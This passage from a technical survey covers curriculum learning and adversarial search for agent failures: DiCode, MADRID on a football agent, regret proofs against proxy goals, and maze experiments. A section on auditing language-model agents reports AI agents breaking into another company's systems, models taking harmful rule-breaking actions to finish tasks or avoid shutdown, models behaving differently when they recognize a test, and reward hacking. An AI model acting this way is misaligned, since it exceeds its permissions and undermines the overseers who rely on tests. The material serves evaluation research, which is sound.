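All the methods above choose among settings that a designer made adjustable. DiCode removes much of this restriction by having a large language model write levels as programs. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) tests it on Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights through a series of underground floors. Earlier methods applied to Craftax select only the random seed that determines the terrain. A DiCode program can also set the player's starting equipment, place creatures and resources, change the rules of combat and define the goal. Each program produces a new layout on every attempt, so it describes a family of levels.

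The cycle has four steps:

1. Choose a parent program from an archive. The agent must succeed on it at least half the time and on each of its existing offspring less than a quarter of the time. Among the eligible parents, those with higher learnability are more likely to be chosen.
2. Give the language model a description of the parent and the agent's success rates, and ask for a description of a new level.
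3. Have the model turn the description into code.
4. Run the code briefly and discard it if it fails.

The agent trains on the new levels, on archived levels replayed according to learnability, and on the ordinary game, which always gets 20% of the simulation budget. In one lineage, an early program gave the agent ready-made workstations and nearby resources for making iron armour. Once the agent could reliably make the armour, the model wrote a new version without that help.

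DiCode reached an average return of 48.55 on 1,024 unseen worlds after two billion steps, about 17% more than the 41.59 of the next best method, which trained an agent on the ordinary game without selecting levels. Replay and Sampling for Learnability therefore gained nothing here from choosing among terrains. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of attempts, compared with 15%, and defeated gnome warriors in 15%, which none of the other agents managed.

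Mitsides and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. When the model could set only the goal and not the starting conditions or rules, the return fell to 42.82. When it wrote levels without seeing the parent or the agent's results, the return fell to 41.12. Choosing parents at random reduced the average return less, to 46.44, but success against the gnomes fell almost to zero. Smaller language models also gave worse results.

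DiCode has a wider level space but no minimax regret guarantee, because it uses learnability instead of regret and aims at a high average return in one target game. It seeks levels that the agent solves about half the time, and many of these are easier than the real game, so it is better for teaching an agent than for finding its worst failures. The game engine also stays fixed, so the model can rearrange and adjust the game's mechanics but can't invent new ones. Someone also has to write an interface for each new game.

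The reward also needed adjusting. Craftax rewards simple actions such as eating and collecting materials, and without a large bonus for completing a level's goal, agents collected these easy rewards and ignored the goal. The language model then could not distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the agent was ignoring, because both had low success rates. Adding the bonus fixed this in Craftax. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that levels decided by luck could still keep a high learnability score indefinitely, and suggest also tracking whether the success rate is changing.

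## MADRID: searching for the failures of a finished football agent

The methods described so far search for levels to train on, so the agent changes during the search. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID, which instead searches for the failures of an agent that has finished training. It looks for starting positions in simulated football from which weaker players do better than the agent, and it never updates the agent. Of all these methods, MADRID is the closest to the probing step of the train-probe-randomize loop. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), presents it as a way to test an agent that a developer can run but not look inside.

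### The agent under test

The agent, TiZero, plays Google Research Football, a simulation of 11-a-side football in which a match lasts 3,000 steps. One network controls a team's ten outfield players, and a simple built-in program controls the goalkeeper. At each step, each outfield player receives 268 numbers describing itself, the ball, the other players and the match, and picks one of 19 actions, such as moving, sprinting, passing or shooting.

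Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *TiZero*, trained the agent for 45 days without human examples. It began with easy situations close to the opposing goal, worked through ten levels of difficulty, and then played against a pool of its earlier versions. In their evaluation it won 85% of its matches and lost 6.5%.

The reward is 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. Because goals are rare, Lin and colleagues added small rewards of 0.0001 for each step in possession of the ball and 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal. They also penalised players for crowding together or leaving the pitch. These additions matter when deciding whether a failure comes from a wrong objective.

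### An archive of starting positions

A level in MADRID is a starting position, given by the coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. Play lasts at most 128 steps and stops at the first goal. The result is 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 otherwise.

To estimate regret, Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 reference policies as yardsticks. Forty-eight are versions of TiZero saved during its training, and three are the game's own bots (easy, medium and hard). They do the job of PAIRED's antagonist, except that none of them learns. For each level,

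Estimated regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

The first term is the reference policy's average result against TiZero, and the second is TiZero's average result against a copy of itself when it plays the same side from the same position. The estimate can range from −2 to 2. Apart from chance, it can't exceed the true regret, because the best possible policy would do at least as well as the reference.

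MADRID keeps its levels in a grid called an archive. It takes this idea from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution of each kind instead of the single best one. MADRID sorts levels by the ball's position, dividing the pitch into 160 cells. Each reference policy has its own set of cells, so the archive has 8,160 in total. Each cell holds the highest-regret level found so far for that ball position and reference policy.

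Here is one iteration, with invented results:

1. The search draws a stored level together with its reference policy, say a saved version of TiZero from halfway through training.
2. It shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. The reference policy plays the new position against TiZero four times. It scores three times, and the fourth attempt ends without a goal, so its average is 0.75.
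4. TiZero plays the same position against itself four times. The side that the reference policy had played scores once and never concedes, so its average is 0.25.
5. The estimated regret is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.
6. The ball has moved into a neighbouring cell, where the stored level for this reference policy has a regret of 0.25. The new level replaces it, and the level from step 1 keeps its own place.

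Small changes add up over many iterations, as they do with ACCEL's edits. But in MADRID a new level can replace only the one in its own place, so variations on a single bad position can't crowd out levels from the rest of the pitch. The experiments used CMA-ME, a refined version of the algorithm that adapts its random changes to what has worked so far. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days on one GPU and ten CPUs.

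### What the search found

On random starting positions, TiZero did slightly better on average than the reference policies, but a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero on about 90% of the positions that MADRID generated. The reference policies scored against TiZero within the 128 steps about 70% of the time, and most of the other attempts ended without a goal.

The 90% figure is for positions that the search kept because TiZero did badly there. It shows that the search works and that such positions exist all over the pitch, but it doesn't measure how often TiZero would face one in a match.

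Some of the stored positions are probably there by luck. Suppose that from some position the reference policy and TiZero each score in half of their attempts and never concede. With four attempts each, the reference policy will appear ahead by 0.5 or more about one time in seven, and the archive keeps the highest estimate. Rutherford and colleagues guarded against this by running the worst levels a second time, which MADRID does not do. Still, luck can't explain weaknesses that recur across positions.

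Building new positions from stored ones helped. A version that kept the archive but drew every new position at random did nearly as well early on, then fell behind. As reference policies, later saved versions of TiZero exposed higher regret than early ones, and the bots were about as useful as versions from the middle of training. Regret also tended to be higher when the ball was near the goal that the reference policy was attacking. One position reached a regret of 1.75, which means the reference policy usually scored from it while TiZero, playing the same side, usually conceded.

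### From positions to named weaknesses

The archive contains coordinates and scores, not explanations. Samvelyan and colleagues replayed the highest-regret levels, compared TiZero's play with the reference policy's from the same position, and described the difference in words. They named 11 weaknesses:

| Weakness | What TiZero does | What the reference policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Offside | Passes to a clearly offside teammate and gives away a free kick | Runs at the goal and scores |
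| Own goals | Shoots at its own goal | Counterattacks, often scoring |
| Slow opponents | Tries to block a slow attacker instead of tackling | Walks past three defenders and scores |
| Shooting position | Shoots from a narrow angle | Moves to a better position first |
| Passing | Shoots and is blocked | Passes to a better-placed teammate, who scores |
| Shooting while running | Shoots at a sprint and often misses | Stops sprinting before the shot |
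| Confused behaviour | Sprints back and forth with the ball | Attacks the goal |
| Defensive positioning | Leaves the attacker room to shoot | Closes in and takes the ball |
| Team movement | Runs back as a team, leaving one attacker alone near the opposing goal | Moves the attacker into a better position |
| Hesitation | Waits before shooting and loses the ball | Shoots at once |
| Missed chances | Gives up on a ball it could reach first | Beats the goalkeeper to the ball and scores |

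The score doesn't always show which side is at fault. It compares two policies in the same role, but in the case of the slow opponent the weakness is in the TiZero team that defends against both. Someone has to watch the play to notice this.

### Missing skills or proxy goals

Most of these weaknesses look like capability failures. TiZero loses as much reward for an own goal as it gains for a goal, and none of the added rewards favours own goals. Poor shooting angles and missed chances also look like errors of execution or judgement. Many of the positions are probably unlike those in a normal match, and TiZero trained only against copies of itself. If those copies always sprinted too, it had little chance to learn to tackle a slow attacker.

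Two of the weaknesses, shooting while running and trouble with slow opponents, come from TiZero's habit of sprinting all the time. The habit is consistent, as a proxy goal would be, but sprinting isn't an outcome to reach, so under the criterion of Langosco and colleagues it would fit a fixed rule better than the pursuit of a goal.

The offside passes are harder to classify. Lin and colleagues included markers for possibly offside teammates in TiZero's input, and the game enforced the offside rule during training, so the agent had the information it needed. Bad judgement about when to pass explains both the offside passes and the agent's shots when a pass would have led to a goal. Samvelyan and colleagues likewise attribute the offside passes to a poor grasp of the rules. Another possibility is that the reward for passing taught the agent to value passes for their own sake. It passes about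 19 times a match, compared with 11.5 for the next most frequent passer in Lin and colleagues' tests. But an agent with that proxy goal would be unlikely to shoot when a pass would have led to a goal.

The player who sprints back and forth with the ball could be collecting the reward for possession. With TiZero's discount factor of 0.999, however, keeping the ball forever would be worth only 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1, or a tenth of a goal, so it would be better than trying to score only where the chance of scoring was very low. If this were the cause, TiZero would be pursuing the reward it was trained on, and MADRID would record the behaviour as regret because it counts only goals. The behaviour would then be a fault in the reward, not goal misgeneralization.

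The team's run back together towards its own goal may be the best candidate for behaviour driven by a proxy goal, because the players move purposefully to the wrong place. Nobody has tested this, but a developer could vary the ball's position and see whether the team still runs to the same spot. The tuning test of Shah and colleagues would help with all 11 weaknesses, but it requires further training, which Samvelyan and colleagues left to future work.

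MADRID would also miss some proxy goals. Forty-eight of the 51 reference policies come from TiZero's own training, so a proxy goal they all shared would produce little regret. The bots help because they have a different origin, and comparing TiZero with them is how the researchers noticed its reluctance to pass. No level moves the goals, so the search also can't show whether attackers head for the goal itself or for the end of the pitch where it has always stood.

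### What a frozen agent makes easier, and what it costs

MADRID's results are much easier to interpret because the agent no longer learns. In Prioritized Level Replay, a level's score may be out of date because the agent has changed since it was scored. TiZero does not change during the search, so every score remains valid and a developer can replay any stored level later. A level leaves the archive only when the search finds one with higher regret. Each level also comes with a policy that did better there than TiZero, so the developer has something to compare the agent with, which a replay buffer does not provide.

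Because TiZero is frozen, the search can't show whether its weaknesses can be fixed. Training on the offside positions might teach TiZero the rule, or it might only teach it not to pass in those positions. A search that runs during training also uncovers new weaknesses as the agent overcomes old ones, whereas a frozen agent keeps its old ones. The archive's 160 cells guarantee variety in the ball's position but not in the type of failure, so one glaring weakness may fill many places in the archive and hide a subtler one that occurs with the ball in the same cells.

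*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The search keeps the model fixed and varies 25 settings, including the positions of objects, the camera and the light. The method then adds the missing step by fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts in the difficult environments. In simulation, the fine-tuned models were more robust than both the originals and models tuned on data from two simpler searches.

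Zhao and colleagues give a score of zero to any environment where all four attempts fail, because the model needs some successes to learn from. This filters out impossible environments, but also many of the worst real failures. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all four attempts about two times in three. Their archive sorts environments by the model's internal activations at the start of an attempt. This saves the developer from choosing what should vary, but makes the archive harder to interpret than MADRID's, which uses plain features such as the position of the ball.

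### Searches on language-model agents

Samvelyan later applied the same kind of archive to language models in a method called Rainbow Teaming. It sorts prompts by type of risk and style of attack, uses one language model to vary them and another to judge which responses are worse, and keeps the most effective prompt for each combination of risk and style. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) treats such methods as the main way archive search reached language models.

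By 2026 researchers were also generating whole scenarios to test language-model agents for misbehaviour. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes Petri, a widely used tool in which an auditor model invents a situation and plays its users and software, the model under test acts in it, and a judge model grades the transcript. The judge's grade replaces regret, since there is no reference policy to compare with. The auditor starts from a description of the behaviour to bring out, so a person must already have thought of that behaviour. MADRID needed no such description, so nobody had to suspect a problem with offside beforehand. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, found that auditing agents could elicit the behaviours behind the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but the amount of computing needed varied greatly between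 behaviours.

High rates of misbehaviour in such tests show that models can be pushed into misconduct, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, generated 16 dilemmas in which breaking a rule would help an agent finish its task or avoid being shut down. They ran ten models 25 times on each. The share of runs that ended in a harmful action ranged from 22% to 98%, and eight of the ten models exceeded 65%. But the researchers had chosen high-pressure conditions, and half of the six available actions were harmful. When they stated the goal less explicitly, the rate fell from 70.3% to 44.2%.

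Generated scenarios can also be implausible or repetitive. *The Shadow Self* (2026) generates scenarios in stages because a single detailed prompt tended to produce shallow variations on a few patterns. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people reviewed every machine-generated scenario before adding it to the test set.

Realism matters more in audits of language models than in football, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that developers increasingly rely on automated audits before releasing a model, but it cites a comparison in which the audit transcript was judged less realistic than a matching transcript from real use 95% of the time. Having the auditor criticize and revise each of its turns raised the share of audits judged more realistic from 10% to 26%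 for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has the auditor continue the transcript of a real, harmless coding session instead of inventing a situation from scratch.

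## The proof that regret training rules out proxy goals, and what it assumes

MADRID and the training methods before it look for levels where an agent does badly, whatever the reason. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what this kind of search implies for proxy goals. They prove that an agent can come very close to the best average return in training and still pursue a proxy goal after deployment. They also prove that, under several assumptions, an agent that comes close to minimax regret cannot do this in a way that significantly lowers its return on the intended goal. The proofs are short, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions.

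### Distinguishing levels, defined exactly

V(π, θ) means the expected return under the intended goal, not the proxy goal. The agent sees the whole level, so its policy can act differently on each one.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal on that level is also optimal for the intended goal. For example, in a maze with the cheese in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. Training on such a level never discourages a mouse from heading for the corner.

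A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. Suppose the cheese is far from the corner and the best possible return is 0.9. A mouse that walks straight to the corner and stays there is optimal for the proxy goal but earns 0, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9.

The words "at least one" matter because several behaviours can do equally well under a proxy goal. If the proxy goal rewards only the first arrival in the corner, a mouse that goes there and then fetches the cheese does as well under that goal as one that stays. Under the intended goal, the mouse that stays gets no reward, while the other loses only the time spent on the detour.

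Moving the cheese away from the corner does not always create a distinguishing level. If walls enclose the cheese, every policy earns 0 under the intended goal, so the level is non-distinguishing. When C is above zero, there can also be levels in neither class, where pursuing the proxy goal lowers the return under the intended goal, but never by more than C.

### Why a good average leaves room for a proxy goal

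Abdel Sadek and colleagues model deployment as a change in the mix of levels, which they call a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. In training, a share α of the levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, a larger share β are C-distinguishing. The worrying case has α close to 0 and β close to 1, as when a mouse trains almost entirely with the cheese in the corner and then has to find it wherever it is.

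Real training rarely finds the best policy exactly, so the theory covers every policy whose average training return is within some error ε of the best. By Theorem 1, if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, these near-optimal policies include one that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than β · C short under the intended goal.

The proof builds such a policy. Let π\* be a policy that is optimal for the intended goal on every level.

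1. On each distinguishing level, the new policy π does something that is optimal for the proxy goal and falls more than C short under the intended goal. The definition guarantees that such behaviour exists.
2. On every other level, π does anything that is optimal for the proxy goal. On non-distinguishing levels, this is optimal for the intended goal too.
3. In training, π loses at most 1 on a share α of the levels and nothing on the rest:

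   V(π, training) ≥ V(π\*, training) − α ≥ V(π\*, training) − ε

4. In deployment, π loses more than C on a share β of the levels:

   V(π, deployment) < V(π\*, deployment) − β · C

Suppose the best policy earns 0.9 on every maze and the training error is 0.02. A corner-seeking mouse also earns 0.9 when the cheese is in the corner. On each of the other mazes it averages 0.1 rather than 0, because it sometimes comes across the cheese on its way to the corner.

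| Mix of levels | Share of distinguishing levels | Best return | Corner-seeker's return | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1% | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.008 |
| Deployment | 90% | 0.900 | 0.180 | 0.720 |

The corner-seeker's shortfall in training is less than half the permitted error, so a training run that gets within 0.02 of the best average could produce this mouse. If more than 2.5% of the training levels were distinguishing, its shortfall would exceed 0.02. That would rule out this mouse, but not every partial version of the same fault. With 5% distinguishing levels, a mouse that went to the corner on half of them would still be within the permitted error.

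The policies within 0.02 of the best also include one that always goes to the cheese. Theorem 1 shows what is possible but does not predict which of these policies training will find. That depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the model. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to make goal misgeneralization much rarer.

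The argument also applies to failures other than proxy goals. A mouse that froze whenever the cheese was outside the corner would lose 0.9 on 1% of the training levels, or 0.009 on average, so it too would pass. Rare levels contribute so little to the average that the agent can do almost anything on them and still pass.

### Why a small worst-case regret does not

For each policy, minimax regret replaces the fixed mix of levels with the mix Λ, chosen by an adversary, on which the policy's average regret is highest. A policy is approximately minimax-regret if its regret on that mix is within ε of the lowest value any policy can achieve. By Theorem 2, every such policy's return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, for any mix of levels from the level space.

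1. Because the agent sees the level, a single policy can recognize each level and do whatever is best there. This policy has zero regret everywhere, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.
2. The worst-case regret of an approximately minimax-regret policy is therefore at most ε.
3. The deployment mix is one of the mixes that the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret there cannot be higher than ε.
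4. Regret on a mix is the best possible average return minus the policy's own, so the policy's average return is within ε of the best.

In symbols, with π′ ranging over all policies:

Regret(π, deployment) ≤ max over Λ of Regret(π, Λ) ≤ min over π′ of max over Λ of Regret(π′, Λ) + ε = ε

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0.8 on every distinguishing level. The adversary can choose a mix of only those levels, so the mouse's worst-case regret is 0.8, forty times the permitted 0.02. It would exceed that limit even if only one in a million levels in the ordinary training mix were distinguishing.

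This proof does not use the proxy goal, α, β or C. It bounds every shortfall in the same way, whether the mouse heads for the wrong corner, gets lost or stands still, so a developer does not have to guess the proxy goal in advance. But this also means that the theorem is a general result about performance, and goal misgeneralization is only one of the failures it covers.

A proxy goal can also survive training if pursuing it loses little reward. In the researchers' mazes, a reward loses 0.1% of its value with each step, so a detour of 20 steps lowers it by just under 0.02. A mouse that always visited the corner before fetching the cheese would satisfy the theorem with ε = 0.02 if the detour never took more than 20 steps. This is harmless within the level space, but the same habit might lose much more reward in a much larger maze.

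Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse. A policy that is within ε of the best return on every possible mix must be approximately minimax-regret, because one possible mix consists entirely of the level where its regret is highest. Protection against every shift within the level space therefore requires such a policy, although other kinds of training might also produce one. A developer who knew the deployment mix could train on it instead.

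Maximizing worst-case return (maximin) gives no similar protection against proxy goals. If the cheese is walled off in even one maze, every mouse has the same worst-case return, including one that seeks the corner.

### What the proof takes for granted

Step 3 works only if the level space contains the deployment situations. The assistant imagined by Shah and colleagues, which kept booking restaurants during a pandemic, could have had zero regret on every level in a space without pandemics. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reply that they assume only that the agent can train on the distinguishing levels once the search has identified them, not that anyone knows these levels or the proxy goal beforehand. They suggest using simulators and learned models that generate environments to make the level space very wide. If no level available before deployment is distinguishing, they accept that a different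 approach may be necessary, such as an agent that notices unfamiliar situations and takes a penalty to ask an expert for help.

The reply is reasonable for a maze, where making the cheese movable is easy. It is weaker for an assistant, because even a wide simulator contains only the kinds of variation that its makers or its training data supplied. Under the theorem, designers have to build a space that contains the right levels instead of choosing those levels themselves, which is easier but still requires some foresight.

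The proof also assumes that the reward is correct on rare levels. Suppose the program that detects cheese also gives reward for a yellow sponge, and a few levels contain sponges. A mouse that ignores a nearby sponge and walks to distant cheese then has positive regret under this reward. An adversary looking for high regret would offer more of those levels, and the mouse would learn to collect sponges. Regret search thus amplifies mistakes in the reward as well as useful corrections. A developer who checks the reward only on ordinary levels would probably miss the mistake.

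Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may get the reward wrong in such corner cases. They note that research on misleading correlations in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, relies on a similar assumption. They suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain on rare levels and encourage behaviour that is safe under that uncertainty.

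Theorem 2 also assumes that the adversary always finds the worst mix. The researchers relax this assumption by allowing the adversary to fall up to δ short of the highest regret it could cause. If the agent is within ε of the best response to the adversary's mix, its worst-case regret is at most ε + δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the agent's return in deployment is within 0.07 of the best return.

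The bound worsens gradually as δ grows, but δ can be very large when distinguishing levels are hard to find. Suppose an adversary has only found mazes with the cheese in the corner. The corner-seeking mouse has zero regret on all of them and 0.8 on the mazes the adversary missed. This makes δ equal to 0.8 and the bound 0.82, which is almost useless when the best return is 0.9. A developer usually cannot measure δ, because that requires knowing the worst level. Practical adversaries also maximize an estimate of regret, so a poor estimate increases δ. Like PAIRED's guarantee at equilibrium, the theorem describes the result of ideal training and does not prove that any algorithm reaches it.

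Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue more hopefully that more capable AI systems should also be better at finding or constructing the rare levels that expose a proxy goal, so the protection could improve as the agents become more dangerous. This is plausible for the search, but greater capability helps less with estimating regret, because an antagonist that shares the agent's proxy goal does not reveal the agent's shortfall, however skilled it is.

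Finally, step 1 needs an agent that sees the level. Otherwise two levels with different best policies may look the same, and no single policy can be optimal on both. For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the agent is within ε + g of the best return that any policy with the same limited view could achieve in deployment. Here g is a difference between two amounts of irreducible regret:

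g = (lowest achievable worst-case regret) − (lowest achievable regret on the deployment mix)

The T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues show how large g can be. An agent that cannot see which way to turn has a worst-case regret of at least 1. Suppose that deployment consists only of ordinary mazes, where the best return is 0.9 and one policy can achieve it everywhere. Then g = 1 − 0 = 1, and with ε = 0.02 the theorem places the agent within 1.02 of a return of 0.9. An agent that never reaches a goal would satisfy this bound, so the bound does not rule out a proxy goal. If deployment instead consists of both T-mazes in equal parts, the two terms are equal, so g is 0 and the original bound holds, but no agent can do better than guess in those mazes.

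Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider this a limitation of ordinary minimax regret and suggest fixing it with the refinement of Beukman and colleagues. The problem does not arise in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' own mazes, because the agent sees the whole grid.

Even when all the assumptions hold, an agent that falls only slightly short of the best possible return can still do harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that comparing performance with the optimum does not separate disappointing results from harmful ones, so they also compare it with the value of not deploying the agent. Suppose the best possible return is 1 and people would get 0.95 without the agent. A bound of 0.02 on the shortfall then guarantees an improvement, while a bound of 0.07 allows an agent that is worse than none. The distinction hardly matters for a mouse in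 a maze, where doing nothing earns 0, but it matters a great deal for an agent that could damage things that already work.

### Regret when the reward is uncertain

In 2026, researchers applied regret to uncertainty about the reward itself, in language model training rather than mazes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model, but these scores can keep rising after the real quality of the responses has started to fall.

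Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let an adversary choose the reward instead of the level. The adversary may pick any distribution of rewards P within a set distance of the learned reward, and the policy has to keep its regret small for all of them:

min over π of max over P of [max over π′ of V_P(π′) − V_P(π)]

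V_P is the average return if rewards follow P. The policy π′ is what a developer would have chosen if they had known P, so a reward that makes every policy do badly causes no regret.

For a single prompt, the problem has an exact solution. Let r_i be the learned score of response i and π_i the probability that the model gives it. The adversary may change the scores by a total of b. The worst-case regret is

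b + max over i of (r_i − b · π_i) − Σ_i π_i · r_i

The adversary does best by adding its whole budget to one response that has a high score but a low probability. The best defence is to spread some probability over the responses that score nearly as high as the top one. With three responses scored 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 and a budget of 0.5, the formula gives the following results.

| Policy | Probabilities | Worst-case regret | Worst-case average score |
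|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the top response | 1, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Minimize worst-case regret | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Maximize worst-case score | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The policy with the lowest worst-case regret still favours the response with the highest score, whereas the policy that maximizes the worst-case score treats the top two equally. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason regret is less pessimistic. As the budget grows, the policy spreads its probability over more responses and approaches a uniform distribution. As the budget shrinks, the policy returns to always giving the top response.

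A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the practical algorithm estimates the adversary's choice from a sample and adds a bonus to the rewards of the sampled responses. It also increases the adversary's budget as the model moves away from its starting point, since the reward model is likely to become less reliable. In the experiments, the best version reached a peak score of 1.43 on a "gold" reward not used in training. The unmodified algorithm, GRPO, reached 1.27, proximal policy optimization reached 1.20, and training for the worst-case score reached 0.79.

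Instead of assuming that the reward is right, this method assumes that the true reward is within a known distance of the learned one. It also takes the prompts as given, so it does not search for situations that would reveal a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead keep the reward fixed and search over situations.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, show why it matters to limit the adversary. They maximize the worst-case return over all rewards that have a given correlation with a proxy reward, measured in the situations that a reference policy visits. The correlation doesn't limit the reward in situations that policy never visits, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low there. Their guarantee of improvement over the reference policy therefore covers only policies that stay within the situations it visits.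 Switching to regret would not help, because an adversary could make the reward in an unvisited situation arbitrarily high, and every policy that stayed away would have unlimited regret. Any such method needs a limit on how wrong the reward can be in situations that the developer has hardly seen, which often include distinguishing levels.

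## Three maze games: regret search tested against proxy goals

The minimax regret theorem applies to ideal training, in which the adversary always finds the worst mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how well existing methods protect against proxy goals when the adversary is imperfect. They trained a simulated mouse in three maze games, each built around a proxy goal chosen in advance, and varied how often the training levels exposed it. When such levels were rare, mice trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy goal in all three games. Robust replay and ACCEL usually prevented this, but in one game ACCEL did worse than domain randomization because its estimate of regret was biased.

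### Corner, dish and keys

All three games use a 13-by-13 grid, where a program puts a wall on each cell with a probability of 25%. The mouse moves one cell at a time, and an attempt lasts at most 128 steps. As the theorem assumes, the mouse always sees the entire level, which its network receives as a set of on-or-off maps, one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. The discount factor is 0.999, so rewards lose little value when the mouse takes longer to reach them.

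In the first game, the mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish. The dish is worth nothing, but touching it ends the attempt, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish loses its chance at the cheese. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses one to open each chest. It earns 1 per chest and nothing for keys. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, so nearly every key is worth collecting. When there are ten keys and only three chests, a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake will keep collecting them after it has enough.

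| | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a dish | Keys and chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Reach the cheese | Reach the cheese | Open chests |
| Proxy goal | Reach the top left corner | Reach the dish | Collect keys as well as open chests |
| Usual level | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on the dish | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Distinguishing level | Cheese anywhere | Cheese and dish placed separately | 10 keys, 3 chests |
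| Training runs per setting | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Steps per run | 200 million | 200 million | 400 million |

The labels in the table are approximate. In about 7% of the levels with the cheese placed anywhere, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so these levels can't discourage any behaviour. The classification is loosest for keys and chests. If all the keys lie on the way to the chests, greedy collecting does no harm. Delay alone also does little harm, since a chest opened on the last possible step is worth only 12% less than one opened on the first. A mouse that collects too many keys therefore loses much return only if it runs out of steps with chests still unopened.

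### How rare the distinguishing levels were

For each game, the researchers wrote one program to generate the usual levels and another to generate distinguishing ones. They trained on a mixture of the two, with the share of distinguishing levels ranging from 0.001% to 10%, and used 0% and 100% as baselines. After training, they measured each mouse's average return on 256 distinguishing levels.

Training runs 256 copies of the game at once, in cycles of 128 steps. If every copy gets a new level in each cycle, domain randomization goes through about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps. If 0.001% of levels are distinguishing, the agent sees only about 16 such levels. At 1% it sees about 16,000, and at 10% about 160,000.

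Robust replay and ACCEL draw new levels from the same mixture, but they can return to a distinguishing level once they have drawn it, and ACCEL can also edit copies of it. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting position, but could not move the cheese away from the corner or the dish, or change the number of keys and chests. Both methods therefore depended on the few distinguishing levels in the mixture, and had none to replay or edit when the share of those levels was 0%.

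### Two estimates of regret

The researchers ran both robust replay and ACCEL with two estimates of regret:

Sampled estimate = best return the mouse has ever earned on the level − its current average return there

Exact estimate = best possible return on the level − its current average return there

The sampled estimate resembles MaxMC, but it subtracts the mouse's actual returns instead of the critic's predictions. A developer could use this kind of estimate in almost any environment.

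The exact estimate requires a program that solves each level. In the two cheese games, a standard algorithm finds the length d of the shortest path to the cheese, and the best possible return is

0.999^(d − 1)

or 0 if walls block every path. For keys and chests, the solver lists every order in which the mouse could pick up three keys and open three chests, always having a key in hand when it reaches a chest. There are 6 orders for the three scarce objects, 720 ways to choose and order three of the ten plentiful ones, and 5 ways to interleave keys and chests, which makes 21,600 sequences. The solver works out the return of each from the shortest paths between objects and takes the highest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included the solver to simulate a better estimate than is available in practice.

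Suppose a mouse always heads for the corner, and the cheese lies 21 steps away in another direction. The exact estimate of its regret is 0.98 from the start. The sampled estimate is 0 until the mouse reaches the cheese by accident, because until then its best return is no higher than its average. If the mouse reaches the cheese just once, even on its 100th step, it earns 0.91, and the estimate then stays near 0.9 as long as the mouse ignores the cheese afterwards.

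### Where domain randomization failed

Mice trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy goal until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10% in the corner game, 1% in the dish game and 10% in the keys game. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough to make the problem much rarer, but they didn't test smaller positive shares. The share needed thus varies at least tenfold between simple games, and the researchers could not have predicted from the theory which game would need more.

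The theorem about average return had shown that a proxy goal could persist through training on such mixtures, and in these experiments it did, even when thousands of the training levels contradicted it.

### How the adversaries changed the mixture

The researchers also measured how often the adversary chose distinguishing levels, averaged over all of training. With one exception, in the keys game, robust replay and ACCEL chose these levels more often than the underlying mixture supplied them, usually by enough to change the outcome. In the corner game, both methods led the mouse to the cheese with either estimate when only 1% of the levels in the mixture were distinguishing, and some combinations of method and estimate still worked at lower shares.

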